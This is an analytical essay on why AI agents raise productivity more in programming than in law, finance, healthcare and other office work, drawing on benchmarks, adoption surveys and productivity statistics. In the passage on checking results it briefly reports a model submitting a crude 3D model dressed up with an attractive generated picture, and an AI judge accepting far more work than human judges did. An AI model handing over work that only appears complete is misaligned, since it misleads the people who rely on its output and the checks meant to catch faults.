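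In consulting, Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran an experiment in 2023 with staff at Boston Consulting Group. On tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants who used it completed about 12% more tasks and worked about 25% faster. On a task the researchers chose because GPT-4 would do poorly on it, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it. In law, Jonathan Choi and Daniel Schwarcz let students use GPT-4 in exams. It raised their scores on simple multiple-choice questions but not on complex essays, which are closer to a lawyer's work.

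Demirer and colleagues cite a review that puts most effects of this kind at 15–50%. Cui and colleagues' estimate for autocomplete in programming was 26%, which is within that range, so programming wasn't clearly ahead of other work when everyone used chatbots and autocomplete. There is much less evidence on whether other work will also gain from agents. *APEX-Agents* (2026) tested eight agents on 480 tasks from investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers. The best agent in January succeeded on 24.0% of them at the first attempt.

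Gains in other industries can also shrink before they reach customers, as gains in software do between writing code and releasing it. Demirer and colleagues cite research by Reimers and Waldfogel, who found that language models tripled the number of new books on Amazon between 2022 and 2025 while average quality declined.

### Is the work digital?

A program consists of text files, and a coding agent can use the same files and commands as a developer. It can't do physical work such as laying bricks or turning a patient over in bed. AI adoption follows this pattern. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* shows that, across the United States, firms in information, professional services, education and finance use AI the most, while firms in agriculture, transport and construction use it less.

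But nearly all office work is now digital, so this can't explain why programming would gain more than law or accounting. The Remote Labor Index is a set of 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, representing over 6,000 hours of professional work according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. All of this work is done on a computer, yet the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent matched the professional on only 15.8% of projects.

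The kind of digital work seems to matter more. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) collected tasks in 55 fields from people who had done them at work. Graphical programs, such as those for design or video editing, were the main tool for 34% of the public tasks. Agents mostly avoided these programs and wrote scripts instead. Current agents probably do better on work that people do by typing than on work that requires looking and clicking.

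### Can someone check the result cheaply and quickly?

The test for a late-evening invoice runs in seconds, so an agent can repeat it after every edit and correct its own work. Companies that train models can also use such tests to score millions of practice attempts, which is probably a large part of why AI became good at programming.

Automatic checks are harder to build for other work than for programming. The Center for AI Safety made an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until it agreed with people about earlier models. The judge then accepted 17.9% of the projects that GPT-5.5 completed, while human judges accepted 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom in 3D and supply realistic pictures of it. It submitted a crude 3D model and an attractive picture from an image generator. A judge has to open the 3D model in the right program to notice the problem.

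Customer support staff gained 15% without automatic checks, so such checks don't seem to be essential. A worker who knows the subject can check a suggested reply in seconds by reading it. The time a person takes to check the work, compared with the time it takes to do it, may matter more. Support replies are quick to check, but a legal argument is slow to check if the lawyer has to read every case it cites, and so is a software design whose faults will appear only after two years.

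### Can people undo an error?

A software team can usually revert a change to its own servers within minutes. But a lawyer who misses a filing deadline may lose the client's case, and a consultant can't take back advice to close a factory once the staff have left.

Nearly every task has a stage when mistakes are still harmless. A contract binds nobody until the parties sign it, and a wrong figure in a draft report misleads nobody outside the team. Few tasks are therefore completely unsuitable for AI, because a firm can let an AI prepare the work and have a person check it just before any irreversible step. But the person's time then limits how much the firm gains, as review does in software.

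Programming doesn't always do well here either, as CrowdStrike's customers found.

### Has anyone written down the necessary knowledge?

Much of what an agent needs to know about a program is in its code, tests and issue tracker, and models have also learned from a great deal of public code. In other professions, more of the necessary knowledge is missing from the files. When Sun and colleagues classified the failures of Claude Code running Opus 4.7, they found that about three quarters came from misunderstanding the task or taking the wrong approach. They concluded that the main obstacle was a lack of knowledge about the field.

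Some of the missing knowledge is about what a colleague would find suspicious. *DAYJOB* (Finley, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 130 healthcare and finance tasks, written as short requests like those people send each other at work. In one, a clinician asks the agent to interpret some lab results before sending home a patient with Bell's palsy, a weakness of the face that usually passes. The request doesn't mention that the patient's chart records neck pain and slightly slurred speech. The agent should insist on ruling out a torn artery before the patient leaves.

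In another task, someone asks whether there is any reason to hold back a new client's first fund reports. A colleague has entered a share price in South African cents as if it were in rand, so a holding worth about $260,000 appears to be worth $26 million. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, met every requirement in 24.7% of attempts at the healthcare tasks and 23.9% at the finance tasks. Accepting attempts that met at least 90% of the requirements raised these scores to 62.4% and 58.3%, but such an attempt could still miss the most important requirement.

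The support study suggests that nobody has to write the knowledge down as rules. The assistant had learned from past conversations, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that it spread the better workers' unwritten know-how to the others. This would explain why new staff gained most and experts gained little.

This can work where a company has thousands of records of similar cases and knows which ones went well. A law firm that handles three mergers a year has too few records. If one of its partners distrusts a seller because of a conversation ten years ago, there may be no record of it. Codebases have similar gaps, as the rule about London invoices shows, but developers can often find them with a test.

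### May the person using the AI act on its output?

Developers don't need a licence, and in most companies they can merge a change once a colleague approves it. Support workers can send a reply immediately. But a trainee lawyer usually needs a supervisor's approval before giving advice, and many hospital and lending decisions require a particular person's signature.

These rules mostly restrict who may make a decision, and place fewer limits on who may prepare it. If a doctor signs a letter that an AI drafted, the hospital still saves the time someone would have spent writing it. A legislature or professional body can also change the rules if the evidence for AI becomes strong enough.

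Even so, people who could lose a licence will probably spend longer on checks than a developer would. Getting permission can be slow in software too, as with the insulin pump.

### Applying the questions to three tasks

Suppose a web page has a "Pay" button that covers the total on small phones, a hospital doctor has to write a patient's discharge summary, and a bank has to decide whether to lend to a small business.

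| Question | Fixing the web page | Drafting the discharge summary | Deciding the loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the work digital? | Yes | Mostly, but the chart may leave out what the patient said | Mostly, apart from meetings and visits |
| Is it cheap and quick to check? | Yes, by opening the page at several screen sizes | Partly, because a missing fact is easy to overlook | The arithmetic is, but the borrower may take years to default |
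| Can people undo an error? | Yes, within minutes | They can correct the letter, but not a wrong dose the patient has taken | Only partly, because money may be lost or a business may have closed |
| Is there a written record of the necessary knowledge? | Yes, in the code and the issue | Mostly, in the chart | Partly, because the loan officer's knowledge of local trade may not be in the file |
| May the user act on the output? | Yes, after normal review | Only when a doctor has approved it | Only with authority to lend, and the bank may have to give reasons |

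An agent can do nearly all of the work on the web page. For the discharge summary, the time saved depends largely on how long the doctor takes to check the draft. Suppose the doctor needs 30 minutes to write a summary by hand, one minute to request a draft and 12 minutes to check it. If one draft in ten is useless and the doctor has to start again by hand, the average is 1 + 12 + 0.1 × 30 = 16 minutes, which saves 14. But if the doctor has to reread the whole chart to find out what the draft left out, checking might take 30 minutes. The average would then be 34 minutes, 4 more than writing the summary by hand.

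The bank will do better if it divides the work on the loan into parts. Suppose it takes two hours to gather the documents and calculate the borrower's ratios, and another hour to decide. If an AI cuts the first part to 45 minutes, including checks, the total falls from 180 minutes to 105, a saving of 42%, even though a person still makes the decision as before.

The preparation also needs careful checking. In one of Finley and colleagues' tasks, a bank memo gives a borrowing rate of 3.25%, but a later chat message from the chief financial officer, included in the files only as a screenshot, raises it to 5.25%. On a $1 million loan, using the wrong rate would understate the interest by $20,000 a year.

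One bad answer can outweigh four good ones, so it would be a mistake to score each answer and add up the scores. A task that takes longer to check than to do isn't worth delegating, even if it does well on everything else. A bad answer can also show the firm what to change. For example, the hospital could have the AI link each statement in the summary to its source in the chart and list the abnormal results it left out.

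### Differences within an industry

AI's performance can differ more between tasks in the same industry than between industries. In Finley and colleagues' results, the best model's scores for healthcare and finance were less than one percentage point apart. Within finance, the best score for fully correct work was about four times as high on questions about company filings as on junior bankers' tasks. This comparison is rough because it uses different benchmarks, and Finley and colleagues may have aimed to make their healthcare and finance sets equally hard. But the experiment at Boston Consulting Group also found differences between tasks within a single job, with AI helping consultants on some tasks and making them worse at another.

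*GDPval* (2025) covers 44 occupations in nine sectors, with tasks that take an expert seven hours on average. Experts compare an AI's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. In the first results, according to Gizmodo, models did particularly well on the work of rental clerks, inventory clerks, sales managers and software developers, who work in quite different industries. GDPval covers only occupations that are mostly digital, as Epoch AI explains, so these results provide little evidence about physical work.

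Scores can also differ a great deal between fields. Sun and colleagues found that two leading models scored below 25% in education, about 50–55% in business and law, and roughly 55–85% in computational mathematics and in agriculture and the environment. The models did well in agriculture, even though farms are among the lowest users of AI, because *Agents' Last Exam* leaves out physical work. A large farm might gain a lot from AI when modeling crop yields and nothing when picking fruit, so a single figure for agriculture would mislead the people doing either job.

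Task length is also a less useful guide to what AI can do outside programming. On the Remote Labor Index, agents did no worse on projects that had taken professionals longer. The Center for AI Safety cites music transcription, which a skilled person can do quickly but an AI can't yet do well, and digital art, which takes a person hours and an AI minutes. A company's shortest tasks therefore aren't necessarily the safest to delegate to AI.

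### Which industries use AI, and what they have gained

Official surveys show large differences in AI adoption. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives figures for early May. The UK Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) draws on telephone interviews with 3,503 businesses between January and April. *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (Ingham, 2026) gives the UK survey's results by industry, based partly on an analysis by a lettings company that develops AI.

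| Industry | US firms using AI | UK businesses using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Information (in the UK, with communication) | 39.7% | 61% |
| Real estate | Not reported | 45% |
| Finance (in the US, with insurance) | 33.9% | 39% |
| Business services | Not reported | 39% |
| Retail | About 14% | Not reported |
| All industries | 19.8% | 32% |

The two columns aren't directly comparable, because the American survey covers only AI use in the past two weeks. Counting firms also understates how many people work at a company that uses AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 18% of US firms used AI last winter, but 32% did when larger employers count for more. The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026) reports that use among workers is highest in finance and professional services and has grown fastest in manufacturing.

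None of these figures measures benefit. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) similarly argues that records of people frequently asking AI to do a task don't show that it can do the task reliably, because those people may be experimenting or correcting the AI heavily.

Many companies that use AI report small gains or none. In the UK survey, half of adopters reported modest productivity gains, and 64% saw no immediate effect on costs. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. AI was in use at 69% of their firms, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. Even if every firm that reported an effect used AI, those firms would make up only about one in seven of the firms using it. The executives themselves used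 AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

These surveys took place before most companies had much experience with agents, and executives may not notice a small gain. Output statistics don't depend on what executives notice, but they can't separate AI's effect from other causes. The FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that output per worker in the US information sector grew by 13.70% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.17% in the whole economy.

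This is weaker evidence than it looks that the gains are concentrated in one industry, because the sector was already growing much faster than the economy. It has averaged 7.68% a year since 2010, compared with 1.22% for the economy. Both therefore grew about 1.8 times as fast as usual. The sector also includes telecommunications, broadcasting and data centres, while many programmers work for banks, hospitals and other companies outside it. A boom in data centres could raise the sector's output per worker even if nobody in it worked any faster.

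*The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026) found that higher AI adoption went together with higher labour productivity, most clearly for image recognition and process automation. Productive companies may adopt AI sooner, so the link doesn't show how much AI contributed.

An industry's average gain from AI can be small because few firms use it or because it doesn't help those firms much. Suppose that in one industry 40% of the work involves AI, which makes that work 5% more productive. In another, only 10% of the work involves AI, but the gain is 20%. Both industries gain about 2% overall, but the second may have much more to gain from wider use. The gain on the additional work may be less than 20%, though, because early users probably began with the tasks that suited AI best.

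The reasons companies give for not using AI can help separate the two. In the UK, 65% of non-adopters said they lacked a clear business case or proof that AI would pay for itself, which may mean that it wouldn't help or that nobody has tried it. But the share of businesses that considered AI irrelevant to them fell from 51% to 38% in a year, according to Ingham. Their work can't have changed that much in that time, so probably many of them had overlooked existing uses, or the tools had improved.

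### Why other industries might catch up

Coding agents already do other office work, which is one reason to expect similar gains in other industries. The Center for AI Safety tested Claude Code and Codex on the Remote Labor Index, adding little more than a way for them to use graphical programs. When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of projects to a professional standard (Import AI, 2026). By July 2026, the best score was more than six times as high.

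Agents are also improving at routine business processes. *ShellBench* (2026) describes AutomationBench as containing 600 such processes across 47 simulated programs, with company policies that an agent must follow and misleading records. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 41.4% on this benchmark, up from 18.1% for its predecessor.

Other industries can also build the tests and records that help in programming. AutomationBench checks automatically whether the right records have changed, and a company could do the same for its own processes. It could also keep past cases with known answers and try each new model on them. This takes expert time, since Finley and colleagues' tasks typically needed around 50 separate requirements each, but the company can reuse the result. Where a program can't check an AI's work, a second AI can at least criticise it before a person sees it.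 The Center for AI Safety found that this improved results on freelance projects.

A third argument is that programmers, lawyers and accountants can all use the same general model, so an improvement in how it reads long documents or uses a computer may help all of them. Progress can be sudden. On a benchmark of converting printed string quartets into digital scores, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.84 out of 1, up from 0.19 for the previous model. OpenAI also reports a score of 59.3% for GPT-6 Astra on *Agents' Last Exam*, but this shouldn't be compared with the 24% pass rate of the best agent in Sun and colleagues' paper. OpenAI's scores probably include partial credit, since OpenAI lists Claude Fable 5 at 48.7%, while its pass rate in the paper is 22%.

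Finally, every industry uses software and can benefit when it becomes cheaper to make. The direct saving may be small. If an insurer spends 5% of its budget on developing software and its developers release 30% more for the same money, it could get the same software for 23% less, which saves about 1.2% of its budget. The larger benefit would come from programs it couldn't previously afford, such as one that sorts incoming claims. Much of this gain would show up as faster claims handling, so statistics that credit AI's benefits only to software companies would not count it.

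Together, these arguments make it unlikely that agents will remain mainly a tool for programmers. They are more convincing about what AI will be able to do than about how soon companies will benefit. Even with a better model, a lender has to wait just as long to see whether a borrower defaults, and the same people may still have to sign off on decisions.

### A delay or a limit?

Programming may be ahead partly because AI developers worked on it first. *ORQA* (2026) describes research showing that benchmarks for agents lean heavily towards computing and mathematical jobs. Sun and colleagues compared their 55 fields with 16 earlier benchmarks and found 13 fields that none of those benchmarks covered. They suspect that models are also trained far more on tasks close to coding. They argue that progress in a field tends to speed up once it has a widely used test with checkable answers, as happened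 with image recognition. If they are right, much of the current gap between programming and other fields is temporary.

Other parts of the gap could last. No model can make a patient's recovery visible sooner, and more records won't help if a decision depends on something nobody recorded. A limit can also affect only part of the work. An AI may prepare nearly all of a loan file without shortening the hour it takes to decide on the loan.

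The growth in manufacturing and the doubling of UK adoption fit the idea of a delay, but they aren't strong evidence for it. Adoption can double easily when it starts low, and a company may adopt a tool that turns out not to help. These comparisons would be more informative:

- Give successive models the same tasks from programming and other fields. If the other fields reach programming's current scores a year or two later, the gap was a delay. If they stop improving while programming continues, something else is holding them back.
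- Compare fields that have recently gained good automatic tests with fields that haven't. If only the first group catches up, the lack of tests was probably the cause.
- Compare companies in different industries that have used the same tool for the same length of time, and measure finished work. If their gains are similar, low adoption explains much of the difference between industry averages.
- Record how long work waits for a check or a signature. If drafts take minutes but finished cases take as long as before, a better model will make little difference.

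OpenAI's figures are a small example of the first comparison. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the score rose by 23 percentage points on AutomationBench, which covers business processes, and by 21 on Terminal-Bench, where agents type commands to complete tasks, many of them programming. Scores on business processes therefore rose at least as fast. But both benchmarks check answers automatically, so they can't show whether work without such checks will catch up too. The Remote Labor Index is a better guide to that because people judge the results. By July, agents still fell short on more than four fifths of its projects.

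Adoption surveys don't provide the third comparison, because they don't follow finished work in matched companies. A single company can make the last comparison itself. If a bank's AI prepares loan files in minutes but customers still wait a week for an answer, the bank should find out who has to approve the loans and what they are waiting for before it pays for a newer model.
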